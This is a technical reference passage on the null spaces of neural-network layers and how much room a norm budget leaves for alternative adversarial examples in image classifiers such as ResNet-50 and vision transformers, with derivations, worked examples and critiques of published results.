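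The formula implies that, apart from small effects at the edges, a layer with stride s has an image-level null space only if it has fewer than 3s² filters. This is because each new filter position adds, on average, s × s new pixels with three colour values each, and the layer returns one number per filter at that position. The width of the filters does not affect this limit, although it largely determines the patch-level nullity.

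Chen and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 by changing the stride and the number of filters in the first layers of several networks. The null space disappeared at 3s² filters, where s is the stride. This was 3 filters in VGG-16 with a stride of 1, 12 in ResNets and EfficientNet with a stride of 2, and 48 in ResNet-18 with a stride of 4.

### ResNet-50, AlexNet and MobileNet-V3

ResNet-50's first layer has a stride of 2 and 64 filters, far more than the limit of 12. It computes 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 numbers from the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image. The corollary therefore gives an image-level nullity of zero, although Ozbulak's team lists 84 null vectors.

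Those 84 vectors belong to the 7 × 7 window, which has 147 values, so at least 83 independent directions have no effect on the output of the 64 filters. The 84th means that, within rounding error, one of the filters is a combination of the others or is zero. This breaks the corollary's condition that the filters are independent. But even without that filter, the layer returns 790,272 numbers, more than five times the number of pixel values.

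The first layer of the standard PyTorch version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, has 64 filters of 11 × 11 pixels and a stride of 4. Its patch-level nullity is 363 − 64 = 299, the second highest in the survey, but the layer also has more outputs than inputs. MobileNet-V3 starts with 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and a stride of 2, so it again has more than the limit of 12 filters for that stride.

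| Network | Window | Stride | Filters | Limit (3s²) | Patch-level nullity | First-layer outputs | Expected image-level nullity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7 × 7 | 2 | 64 | 12 | 84 | 802,816 | 0 |
| AlexNet | 11 × 11 | 4 | 64 | 48 | 299 | 193,600 | 0 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 3 × 3 | 2 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 200,704 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 64 | 3 | 0 | 3,211,264 | 0 |

Of the 15 networks with first-layer null vectors in the survey, 12 are convolutional. Most of their counts fit the first layer of a ResNet or a MobileNet, for which the corollary gives a count of zero. The other three, DeiT-Tiny, ViT-Base and DeiT-Base, are transformers. The dimensions guarantee null directions only in DeiT-Tiny. ViT-Base has 13 per patch and DeiT-Base has 1, all of which depend on the tolerance.

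### The published ResNet-50 pictures

The corollary conflicts with the earlier pictures, in which Ozbulak and colleagues distort a photograph with null vectors of ResNet-50 and report exactly the same output. If the first layer has no image-level null space, every change to the photograph alters at least one of that layer's outputs.

The team may have added the vectors to a table of image windows instead of the image itself. Software can compute a convolution by first "unfolding" the image into such a table, copying each window into its own row. For ResNet-50 this table has 12,544 rows of 147 values, about 12 times as many numbers as the image, because most pixels appear in several rows. Adding a null vector φ to every row leaves the layer's output unchanged, but the altered table usually no longer corresponds to any image, since copies of the same pixel now have different values.

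This explanation is an inference, but several details support it:

- In the 2022 preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues define the input size of a convolutional layer as the number of elements in the unfolded image. Their remark on convolutions also adds φ to every row of such a table.
- In their rounding-error plot for ResNet-50, all the values are below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If they had tiled an image with 7 × 7 blocks and run the network normally, only about one window in 49 would have lined up with a block. The other windows would generally have produced outputs of ordinary size.
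- With a multiplier of 2048, as in the supplement, a typical entry of the added vector is about 170, while normalised pixel values lie roughly between −2 and 3. Even a small response to the added pattern would have swamped the photograph.

If φ is a uniform colour, it would avoid the problem, because shifted copies of it agree wherever they overlap and only the windows at the padded edges could respond. But uniform colours span only three dimensions, so they can't account for 84 independent vectors.

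However, the supplement states that the repeated vectors can be added "as is" to images, and it doesn't discuss overlap. The article links to the ImageNet data but not to any code, so the published material doesn't settle the question. Anyone with the ResNet-50 weights could settle it by tiling a null vector across an image file and comparing the network's outputs before and after.

If the inference is right, producing the ResNet-50 examples requires access to the network's internal computation, so an attacker who can only supply an image could not reproduce them. That attacker may still find other images with the same output, but not by adding null vectors of the first layer.

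### Entries that don't fit

The survey lists a first-layer nullity of 84 for MobileNet-V3, which is impossible for its standard first layer. A 3 × 3 window in three colours has only 27 values, so the layer's 16 filters leave 11 directions that the layer ignores. The survey does list a nullity of 11 for Lite R-ASPP and Faster R-CNN, which are both available with a MobileNet-V3 first layer.

The figure of 84 listed for MobileNet-V3 matches ResNet-50. The total over all layers, 110,267, also seems too high for a network designed to be compact. It is the highest in the survey and more than twice that of ResNet-50. Ozbulak's team may have measured a segmentation model built on a ResNet and mislabeled it. The entry was already in the 2022 preprint.

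MobileNet-V3 is also the network named in the segmentation examples, including the family of adversarial examples made with ASMA. Whether its first layer came from a MobileNet or a ResNet, the windows overlap, so the corollary gives no image-level null space. Of the two adversarial demonstrations, only the one with ViT-Base uses a network whose null vectors can be added directly to an image.

The entry for RetinaNet, an object detector, is also doubtful. RetinaNet usually starts with a ResNet, whose first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 147 values and so ignores at least 83 directions, but the survey lists 72.

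The lower limit of 83 also affects the comparison with networks trained to resist attacks. An ordinary ResNet-18 has a first-layer nullity of 90, which means seven of its filters are redundant. Three attack-resistant versions have nullities of 84, 83 and 83, so they have one redundant filter or none. No training could bring the nullity below 83 unless the layer's shape changed, so we can learn little from these counts about the link between nullity and robustness.

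### Directions that are almost ignored

A layer with a nullity of zero can still respond very weakly to some changes. With padding, the filter (1, −2, 1) has no null vector, but it responds weakly to a smooth arch that rises from one edge of the signal and falls towards the other. The norm of the output is about 0.2 times the norm of the arch for a signal of six values, and about 0.0002 times for a signal of 224 values.

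Chen and colleagues define the least harmful perturbation as the perturbation δ of Euclidean length 1 that minimizes the length of Aδ. They show that this is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the smallest eigenvalue λ, and that the length of Aδ is then √λ. If λ is zero, δ is an ordinary null vector. Otherwise, δ is a near-null direction, and its effect on the first layer grows in proportion to its size.

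The rounding-error measurement described earlier came from a comparison of four kinds of perturbation on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 images. The first layer of an unmodified ResNet-50 turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 64 × 16 × 16 = 16,384 numbers, so it has no nonzero null vectors. To get exact null vectors, Chen's team replaced this layer with one that has only 10 filters, followed by a second convolution that restores the original 64 channels. The new first layer returns 10 × 16 × 16 = 2,560 numbers, so its image-level nullity is 3,072 − 2,560 = 512.

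They chose a direction within this null space by running PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255 and keeping only the null-space part of the result. They rescaled this part so that its largest entry was again 8/255, then multiplied it to get larger perturbations. The table shows the root mean squared change in the network's final outputs. If ε is 8/255 here too, 32ε is slightly more than the full range of pixel values.

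| Perturbation | ε | 2ε | 4ε | 8ε | 16ε | 32ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null space | 3.63 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.70 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.77 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.20 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.38 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.55 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Least harmful | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 0.0027 | 0.0053 | 0.0105 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1226 | 0.3154 | 0.8112 | 1.7871 | 3.3921 | 5.0009 |
| Adversarial | 6.1994 | 6.3225 | 5.5410 | 5.6122 | 6.6585 | 11.2747 |

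The null-space row comes from a network redesigned to have a null space, so it doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet-50 ignores some changes to an image.

The least harmful row is more relevant to ordinary convolutional networks. Chen's team defines this perturbation for layers without a null space, so they presumably used the original first layer here. The change in output roughly doubles each time the perturbation doubles, as expected for a small effect. At size ε, the change is about 400 times smaller than that caused by Gaussian noise and about 20,000 times smaller than that caused by an adversarial perturbation.

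An attacker could therefore add a near-null change to an adversarial example and usually keep the wrong label, though not exactly the same logits. Chen and colleagues report this measurement only for the weakest near-null direction. They don't report how many other directions have a similarly small effect, which determines how many nearly identical adversarial examples an ordinary convolutional network would allow.

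## How much room a norm budget leaves around an adversarial example

Without a norm budget, an attacker could add null vectors of any length to an adversarial example. But a perturbation counts as adversarial only if its size is at most ε, and the original attack usually produces one that is already close to that limit.

Let A be the matrix by which the first layer multiplies the whole image, and let δ be a perturbation that fools the network within the budget. The null-space search can add a vector n to δ if

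An = 0 and ‖δ + n‖ ≤ ε

The room around δ is the set of all such vectors n. For each n, the input x + δ + n belongs to the same-output family, which is the set of all inputs within the budget that have the same logits as x + δ. The family may also contain other inputs, because later layers can discard further changes.

The room always contains n = 0. If two additions fit within the budget, every weighted average of them does too, so the room is either just n = 0 or an infinite set that includes a line segment.

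A and ε must be in the same units. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) measures ε on images after preprocessing and scaling, so A applies unchanged. If the budget is on raw pixel values, A has to include the normalisation step.

Unless a paper is named, the derivations and estimates below are this reference's own.

### The part of a perturbation that the layer responds to

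Chen and colleagues prove three theorems about splitting a perturbation. In Theorem 3, they show that any perturbation outside the null space can be split in infinitely many ways into a null vector and a remainder, and that the remainder always has the same effect on the layer as the original perturbation.

Theorem 4 gives a formula for the split into a null-space part and a row-space part. If the columns of a matrix U form a basis of the null space, then P = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ projects any vector onto that space, and

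δ = δ_null + δ_row, with δ_null = Pδ and δ_row = (I − P)δ

Here I is the identity matrix. By Theorem 5, two perturbations with the same δ_row produce the same layer output. Chen and colleagues compare such perturbations to points on the same contour line of a map.

Conversely, if two perturbations produce the same output at the first layer, their row-space parts are equal. The difference between those parts is a null vector that also lies in the row space, and the only vector in both spaces is zero. The corresponding lemma by Chen's team covers only row-space parts that point in different directions, but the same proof works for parts that differ only in length.

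All perturbations with a given first-layer output therefore consist of one fixed δ_row plus some null vector n. The two are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

‖δ_row + n‖² = ‖δ_row‖² + ‖n‖²

The perturbation's Euclidean length is smallest when n = 0. Chen and colleagues show in an appendix that δ_row is the unique shortest perturbation with that output.

The row-space part of a perturbation need not have the smallest ℓ∞ norm among perturbations with the same effect on the layer. For example, with the earlier layer whose only row is (2, 1), the perturbation (ε, ε) has row-space part (1.2ε, 0.6ε) and null part (−0.2ε, 0.4ε). Removing the null part reduces the ℓ2 norm from 1.41ε to 1.34ε but raises the largest entry from ε to 1.2ε, so the perturbation no longer fits an ℓ∞ budget of ε.

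### Room under a Euclidean budget

Adding n to δ changes the null part to δ_null + n and leaves the row-space part alone. The sum fits an ℓ2 budget exactly when

‖δ_null + n‖ ≤ √(ε² − ‖δ_row‖²)

The possible null parts therefore fill a ball with this radius, and the ball has as many dimensions as the null space.

In the usual ℓ2 version of PGD, each step follows the gradient instead of its sign. If δ becomes longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. Since gradients lie in the row space, an attack that starts from the original image only adds and shrinks row-space vectors, so δ_null stays zero and the radius is √(ε² − ‖δ‖²).

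If the attack uses the whole budget, the radius is zero and no null vector fits. A small saving makes a large difference, however:

| Share of the ℓ2 budget used | Radius of the room |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87ε |
| 90% | 0.44ε |
| 99% | 0.14ε |
| 100% | 0 |

In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) observe that strong attacks like PGD "nearly always use all of their perturbation budget", and for simplicity they study only perturbations that do.

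A perturbation δ that uses the full budget can still leave room if it has a null part, δ_null. This happens when PGD starts from a random point, because gradient steps never remove the starting point's null part, although shrinking δ reduces it. It can also happen with the update that Olivier and Raj print, which takes sign steps even under an ℓ2 budget, because a sign vector may lie partly outside the row space. In both cases, the radius at full budget is the length of δ_null.

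Some attacks look for the shortest perturbation that works instead of the strongest one within a limit. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) introduces one that moves along the boundary between two classes. With 100 gradient computations per image, it made InceptionV3 misclassify every ImageNet picture the network had originally classified correctly, at an average Euclidean length of 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale. Under the paper's reference limit of 1 for ImageNet, a row-space perturbation of length 0.16 would leave a radius of 0.99. InceptionV3 has no null vectors in its first layer, according to the survey by Ozbulak's team, so the result shows only how little of a budget an attack may need.

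### Why a full sign step leaves no room

An ℓ∞ budget limits perturbations to a box where every entry lies between −ε and ε. Suppose the loss gradient r has no zero entries. Then adding any nonzero null vector to the full-budget sign step, δ = ε·sign(r), moves it outside the box.

The proof has two steps. First, consider any perturbation d in the box. Its dot product with r is

r·d = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + …

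Each term rᵢdᵢ is at most ε|rᵢ|, and it reaches that value only if dᵢ = ε·sign(rᵢ). The sign step is therefore the only perturbation in the box that maximises r·d.

Second, adding a null vector n to δ gives r·(δ + n) = r·δ, because r lies in the row space and so r·n = 0. The box contains only one maximiser, δ, so δ + n can stay in the box only if n is zero.

The sign step usually has a null part, as (ε, ε) did above. An attacker could replace that part with another of the same length and stay within an ℓ2 budget, but not within an ℓ∞ budget, because the sign step already sets every entry to the limit that helps the attack most.

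Even a large null space can leave no room around an adversarial example within the norm budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which computes a single weighted sum of the pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It has 784 inputs and one output, so it ignores 783 independent directions. For this model the fast gradient sign method is exact: it finds the most damaging perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. If all 784 weights are nonzero, adding any nonzero combination of the 783 null directions to one of these perturbations pushes at least one pixel past the ε limit.

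If some entries of r are zero, the proof still shows that n must be zero wherever r is nonzero. Any null vector added to r could therefore change only pixels where the gradient is zero. For instance, a logistic regression may give a weight of exactly zero to pixels at the edge of the image that are black in every training digit, and an attacker could change those freely.

A perturbation can have every entry at ±ε and still leave room. For the layer with row (2, 1), the perturbation (ε, −ε) is a corner of the box, but adding t(1, −2) stays inside the box for every t from −ε to 0. At t = −ε the result is (0, ε), and both perturbations raise the output by ε. An attacker who wanted to raise the output would instead choose (ε, ε), which raises it by 3ε and leaves no room. The room disappears because the attack is as strong as the budget allows, at least to first order.

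### Attacks that have converged

PGD has converged when another step leaves δ unchanged. The sign step moves every entry δᵢ whose gradient is nonzero, so such an entry stays the same only if clipping reverses the move. It must then equal ε·sign(rᵢ), where r is the gradient at the attacked image x + δ. This gradient also lies in the row space, so the proof applies and the norm budget leaves no room around the converged adversarial example.

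Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, describe each PGD step as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, whose solution lies at a corner of the box. When they ran PGD until it converged on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, with a budget ε of 8/255, most of the resulting noise was at ±ε. ImageNet gave similar results. *Square Attack* (2019) reports the same pattern for successful ℓ∞ perturbations, although the attack it introduces uses no gradients.

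Since "most" is not "all", a real PGD run can leave a little room. Its extent follows from an identity that holds for every member δ′ = δ + n of the family:

Σ |rᵢ|(ε − sign(rᵢ)δ′ᵢ) = ε Σ |rᵢ| − r·δ

The right-hand side is how far the attack falls short of the best possible first-order result, and it doesn't depend on n. On the left, each bracket is the distance of one entry from its best value, weighted by the size of the gradient there. If the attack reaches 99% of the best possible r·δ, the weighted average distance is 1% of ε in every member of the family, so the members can differ noticeably only in pixels where the gradient is weak.

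This remaining room is also harder to find than it appears from the basic search. Suppose k entries in one patch are at their limit. A null vector fits only if it moves each of these entries inwards or leaves it unchanged. If the vector's signs are random, the chance that some positive or negative multiple of it fits is 2^(1−k), or about 1 in 500,000 for k = 20.

Combining several null vectors improves the odds. A theorem published by James Wendel in 1962 gives the chance that a random set of such conditions has a solution. Ozbulak's team found 13 null directions for a patch in ViT-Base. With that many, the chance is one half when 26 of the patch's 768 entries are at their limit and about 1 in 10,000 when 52 are, so the room would practically disappear once 7% of the entries reached the limit. The signs in a real attack should be even less favourable than random ones, because the attack sets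 them to match a row-space vector.

If there is room, linear programming can find it. The attacker picks a random direction c and looks for the n that maximises c·n, subject to An = 0 and every entry of δ + n staying within the budget. In a vision transformer, each patch gives a separate problem with 768 unknowns.

### Attacks that stop early

If every entry of δ has magnitude at most ε′, where ε′ < ε, then adding any null vector with entries of magnitude up to ε − ε′ keeps the total perturbation within the budget. An attack that succeeds at 2/255 under a budget of 8/255 therefore leaves room for every null vector with entries of magnitude up to 6/255. An entry of n can be larger than this where it has the opposite sign to the same entry of δ. If an entry of δ is +2/255, for example, the same entry of n can be as low as −10/255.

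Chen and colleagues run PGD with steps of 1/255, so an attack that starts from the original image needs at least eight steps to change any entry by the full 8/255. An attacker who checks the label after each step can stop once it is wrong, and if that happens after the second step, no entry has changed by more than 2/255. Chen and colleagues run all 20 steps, which gives most entries enough steps to reach the limit.

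With a random start, the entries of δ are spread across the range from −8/255 to 8/255 before the first step. Some are close to the limit, so the guaranteed margin ε − ε′ is almost zero. There may still be room in all null directions, but an attacker has to check each entry separately to see how large n can be.

The margin also limits the scaling factor β in the null-space search. A null vector of length 1 on a patch with 768 values has at least one entry of magnitude 1/√768 (about 0.036) or more. To keep every entry within 6/255 after scaling, β can be at most about 0.65 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and less if the vector is concentrated in a few pixels.

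Attackers can also reserve room by running the attack with a budget of 2/255 and leaving the rest for null vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work on undefended networks. When they moved one MNIST digit along a single sign direction, the wrong labels were stable across a wide range of step sizes. An attacker could therefore often shrink a successful perturbation and keep the wrong label.

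Reducing the attack from 8/255 to 2/255 lowers its success rate. Every image that the network misclassifies at 2/255 is also misclassified at 8/255, but many images withstand the smaller attack and not the larger one. A large family of adversarial examples is therefore easiest to produce around images that the network misclassifies under a much smaller attack.

### A worked attack on the three-input network

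The small network from earlier computes h₁ = x₁ + x₃ and h₂ = x₂ + x₃ and predicts class A if the score h₁ − h₂ is positive. Its null vectors are the multiples of (1, 1, −1).

For the input x = (0.50, 0.45, 0.20), the layer returns h = (0.70, 0.65), so the score is 0.05 and the prediction is class A. The attack δ = (−0.04, 0.04, 0), which is within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, changes h to (0.66, 0.69) and the score to −0.03, so the prediction becomes class B.

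Adding t(1, 1, −1) gives the total perturbation (−0.04 + t, 0.04 + t, −t). Its first entry is at least −0.1 only if t is at least −0.06, and its second is at most 0.1 only if t is at most 0.06. The third entry allows any t from −0.1 to 0.1, so it adds no further restriction.

| t | Total perturbation | Altered input | Score | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | (−0.10, −0.02, 0.06) | (0.40, 0.43, 0.26) | −0.03 | Yes |
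| 0 | (−0.04, 0.04, 0) | (0.46, 0.49, 0.20) | −0.03 | Yes |
| 0.06 | (0.02, 0.10, −0.06) | (0.52, 0.55, 0.14) | −0.03 | Yes |
| 0.07 | (0.03, 0.11, −0.07) | (0.53, 0.56, 0.13) | −0.03 | No |

At t = 0.06 the first input value is higher than in the original, although the attack began by lowering it. The network's response depends only on the difference between x₁ and x₂, which is the same in every row.

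Now suppose the attacker uses the full budget, with δ = (−0.1, 0.1, 0). The score falls to −0.15, a much clearer error. But only t = 0 stays within the budget, because a negative t would push the first entry below −0.1 and a positive t would push the second above 0.1. The attack doesn't change x₃ because the gradient's third entry is zero here. Leaving x₃ unchanged doesn't make room for any other t, since every nonzero multiple of (1, 1, −1) also changes x₁ and x₂.

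For attacks of the form (−a, a, 0), the score is 0.05 − 2a and t can range from −(0.1 − a) to 0.1 − a. The attack succeeds once a exceeds 0.025, and just above that value, t can still reach almost 0.075 in either direction. Larger values of a push the score further below zero but shrink the family of adversarial examples.

The result is similar under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The perturbation (−0.04, 0.04, 0) has length 0.057 and lies in the row space, so a null-space vector added to it can have length up to √(0.01 − 0.0032), or about 0.082. The null-space vector (1, 1, −1) has length √3, so its multiplier t can range from about −0.048 to 0.048. The attack (−0.071, 0.071, 0) uses the whole budget, so again only t = 0 is allowed.

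### Black, white and the pixel range

Image values can't go below 0 or above 1. *Square Attack* combines this limit with the norm budget ε by letting each value xᵢ move only between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε). A mid-grey pixel value can move over a range of 2ε, but a pure black or white one can move over a range of only ε.

The proof for the full sign step also applies to this smaller box. The best perturbation sets each entry with a positive gradient to its upper limit and each entry with a negative gradient to its lower limit, so it is again unique, with no room around it.

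A pure black or white patch can leave no room for a null vector n, even where the attack's perturbation δ is zero. In a black patch with δ = 0, n can have no negative entries, because pixel values can't go below black. Suppose also that some combination of the layer's filters has only positive weights, so that it responds to overall brightness. The dot product of n with that combination must be zero, but any positive entry in n would make it positive. So n must be zero throughout the patch, whatever the budget. The same holds for pure white patches with the signs reversed. Overexposed skies and plain white product backgrounds would then contribute nothing to the family of adversarial examples, even in a vision transformer with a large null space.

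### Saving the image as 8-bit values

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) distinguishes adversarial examples made of real numbers from those made of the whole numbers an image file can store. It defines the discretization error as the largest error in converting one into the other.

If the original is an 8-bit image, rounding never makes a perturbation exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because a change of at most eight steps of 1/255 rounds to at most eight steps. Rounding can make it exceed a budget that isn't a whole number of steps. For example, the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 is 76.5 steps, so a change that uses the full budget may round up to 77.

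For Euclidean budgets, *Walking on the Edge* gives a simple estimate. If the rounding error of each value is spread evenly across one step, its average square is (1/255)²/12. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the total error has a typical length of

√(150,528/12) / 255 = 112/255 ≈ 0.44

By this estimate, a perturbation of length 1 would grow to about 1.09 and exceed a budget of 1. The estimate applies when the perturbation is large compared with a rounding step. When the changes are much smaller than a step, rounding tends to erase them.

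Rounding makes a collision approximate to the extent that the rounding error lies in the row space of A. If the error behaves like random noise, the share of its squared length in the row space equals the rank of A divided by the number of pixel values. In DeiT-Tiny, three quarters of all directions lie in the null space, so the row-space error has a length of about 0.22, compared with 0.44 for the full rounding error. In ViT-Base with 16 × 16 patches, almost all of the 0.44 lies in the row space.

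Rounding still has little effect on the logits. For a linear score with weights of equal size, a full attack at 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image shifts the score about 11,000 times as much as typical rounding error does. The ratio will differ for a deep network, but rounding should change the label only if the attack ended very close to a class boundary.

Attacks that look for the shortest perturbation end close to the decision boundary. *Walking on the Edge* notes that rounding sometimes moves such images back into their true class. When the attack rounded only at the end, its perturbations had an average length of 1.43 on ImageNet. Rounding at every step, so that later steps could correct the error, reduced the average to 0.32, and adjusting the length of each step in advance reduced it to 0.28.

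In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner ignore the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers during the attack, then round the result. If rounding weakens the attack, they change one pixel value at a time until it works again. This search never failed for their attacks. An attacker could use it to restore the wrong label for each member of a same-output family, although the members' logits would no longer match exactly.

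Rounding also makes the infinite family finite, and it can reduce a small family to a single image. In the earlier example of an attack that reaches 99% of the best first-order result, the weighted average distance from the corner is 1% of 8/255, or 0.08 of a storage step. Entries within half a step of the corner round to the corner, so most members of this family would be saved as nearly or exactly the same image.

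### The claim that the additions respect the attack's limit

The claim by Ozbulak and colleagues that their additions respect the attack's ℓ∞ limit could mean two different things.

They may have limited only the added vector n, keeping each entry within ε, so the total change could be as large as 2ε. If PGD had converged, any nonzero addition would push at least one pixel past the original limit, except in the rare case where it changes only pixels with zero gradient. The new images might look no worse to a person, but they would not be adversarial examples under the original budget.

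Alternatively, the total change δ + n may stay within ε, as the definition requires. This is possible if PGD stopped early or ran with a smaller limit than the one used to judge the result. It is unlikely after a long PGD run on ViT-Base, because each patch has only 13 null directions, and there is practically no room to move along them once a few dozen of the patch's entries have reached their limits.

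The team could also have clipped the sum back into the budget, but clipping usually adds a row-space component, so the predictions would be similar instead of identical.

We can't tell from the published figure which of these cases applies. We could tell if we knew ε and the largest pixel difference between each new image and the original photograph.

The team's broader claim that each adversarial example may come with countless others is too strong if the others must come from the first layer's null space. It holds if the network has image-level null directions and the perturbation leaves some budget unused in the pixels where a null direction would increase it. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget in every pixel, with every sign matching a nonzero gradient, has no other adversarial examples of this kind within the budget.

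## Other inputs that share an adversarial example's output

A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget can leave no room to add null vectors of the first layer. Other images within the budget may still have the same logits, because later layers discard information too. Two images may produce different values at the first layer but identical values at the tenth, which makes their outputs identical. Chen and colleagues show that the full set of changes that don't affect a network's output is the union of the sets that its individual layers cancel, and the null-space search covers only the first layer's set.

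Calculations without a named paper are again this reference's own.

### The equation for later layers

Let F(x) stand for the values that reach some later layer when the input is x. Suppose the layer returns the same output for F(x) and for F(x) + h. To make use of this, an attacker has to find a change δ to the image that solves

F(x + δ) = F(x) + h

At the first layer, F(x) is x itself, so the solution is δ = h. At later layers, F is usually nonlinear, and the equation may have no solution, as in the one-input network that computes 3x. If a solution exists, the attacker usually needs an iterative search to find it, and it may exceed the norm budget.

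The possible choices of h depend on the type of layer. Chen and colleagues work them out for four common types:

| Layer | Changes that leave its output the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Positive entries stay the same; the others can take any value up to zero | (3, −5) → (3, −1) |
| Max pooling | The largest value in each region stays the same, though its position can change | (4, 1, 2, 0) → (0, 4, 3, 1) |
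| Average pooling | The changes in each region add up to zero | (4, 1, 2, 0) → (2, 2, 2, 1) |
| Softmax | Every entry changes by the same amount | (2, 0) → (5, 3) |

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. Two inputs whose logits all differ by the same constant get the same label and confidence, but they don't belong to one same-output family, which requires identical logits.

A null vector of a weight matrix can be added to any image without changing the layer's output, but the changes that a ReLU or max-pooling layer discards depend on the image. For example, if we subtract 1 from the first output of the three-input network's first layer and then apply a ReLU, the input (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) gives (−0.2, 0.9) before the ReLU and (0, 0.9) after it. Raising x₁ by up to 0.2, or lowering it by any amount, doesn't change the result, although (1, 0, 0) is not a null vector of the weights. If x₁ starts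 at 0.6, the first unit is active, so any change to x₁ alone changes the output.

Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU map different numbers to different outputs, so they create no shared outputs beyond those from the weights' null space. GELU, the usual activation in vision transformers, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and climbs back towards zero as they become more negative, so every negative input except the one at the bottom of the dip shares its output with exactly one other. This gives an attacker isolated alternatives rather than a continuous range.

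### What a ReLU layer ignores

A linear layer with at least as many outputs as inputs usually has no null space, so it gives every input a different output. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to do the same.

The reason is easiest to see in a layer without bias terms, where a unit that is active for x is inactive for −x. Two separate groups of units therefore respond to x and to −x, and each group needs at least n units to distinguish changes in all n directions.

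Checking whether a particular ReLU layer gives every input a different output is also harder than computing a null space. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

*Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) describes the shape of the set of collisions for a single image. Suppose the layer has d inputs and the image activates N₊ of its units. Another input to the layer gives the same output if it keeps each active unit at its current value and each inactive unit at or below zero. If N₊ is smaller than d, these conditions define a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, inside a flat space of at least d − N₊ dimensions. Any weighted average of points in the polytope is also in it, so an attacker who has a few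 corners can generate as many more collisions as they want by varying the weights.

Li's team searches for the corners directly among images, using gradient descent to keep the active units close to their target values while pushing one chosen inactive unit as far below zero as possible. Choosing a different unit gives a different corner. The active units never match their targets exactly, so the collisions are approximate.

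An experiment on MNIST used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and found five corners that collide with an image of a 7. The network labelled all 2,000 random mixtures of these corners as 7, with probability 1.0. A second search started from another image and ended with pictures that are clearly not 7s, but the network labelled their mixtures as 7 just as confidently. The corners were about 1.3 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 10.2 for an average pair of MNIST images. The ReLU wasn't essential to this result, because the first layer has 784 inputs and 256 outputs and would ignore at least 528 directions even with every unit active.

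Their test on VGG-16 is more informative, because that network's first layer has no null vectors. They matched the features at a fully connected layer near the end, and all 2,000 mixtures again got the target's label. In a harder version, they built the images from patches of real photographs so that people could see the differences. Mixtures based on a picture of a church all got the label "cleaver", but with an average probability of 0.800, compared with 0.999 for the target image, so the logits had clearly changed. The search also has no norm limit, so the results don't show how many collisions lie within 8/255 of a given photograph.

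### Null directions of the final layer

The last layer of a classifier is linear, so its null space is easy to compute. Zou, Su and colleagues consider a final layer that turns l features into m logits in *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*. At least l − m independent directions in feature space leave the output unchanged. Well-known ImageNet networks have 2,048 or 4,096 features and 1,000 classes, so they have at least 1,048 or 3,096 such directions.

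Zou and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples exist almost everywhere because of these directions. Given an image x and an image x′ of another class, they expect that an imperceptible change to x can usually give it the features of x′ plus some multiple of a null direction. The altered image would have exactly the same logits as x′. They don't prove this conjecture. Their theorems treat every feature vector as possible, so a point can move infinitely far along a null direction. In ResNet-50, however, the features are averages of ReLU outputs and can't be negative, so moving along most null directions soon gives vectors that no image produces.

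The three-input network has a null direction of this kind. Its score is h₁ − h₂, so equal changes to h₁ and h₂ cancel in the final layer. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the input raises both by 1, which changes the hidden layer but not the score.

This allows changes to the adversarial example that the first layer's null space did not. The attack (−0.1, 0.1, 0) on the input (0.50, 0.45, 0.20) used the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and adding any nonzero multiple of (1, 1, −1) would exceed it. But x₃ can still move by 0.1 in either direction. Every input from (0.40, 0.55, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.55, 0.30) is within the budget and has the score −0.15.

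### The Jacobian

The Jacobian combines the effects of all the layers in one matrix, J. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which logit i changes when pixel value j changes. For a small change v to the image x,

z(x + v) ≈ z(x) + Jv

so the logits stay the same, to first order, if Jv = 0. With 1,000 logits and 150,528 input values, J has 1,000 rows and its rank is at most 1,000. Its null space therefore has at least 149,528 dimensions at every image where J exists. This includes ResNet-50, whose first layer is expected to have no image-level null vectors at all.

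ResNet-50 loses these directions in stages. Its last group of convolutional layers outputs 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers, 50,176 fewer than the image has, which guarantees at least that many null directions. Averaging over the 49 positions leaves 2,048 numbers and raises the guaranteed total to 148,480. The final layer guarantees another 1,048.

Every null vector of the first layer is also a null vector of J. In DeiT-Tiny, 112,896 null directions come from the first layer and at least 36,632 more come from later layers. Unlike the first-layer directions, those from later layers differ from image to image and work only over a limited distance.

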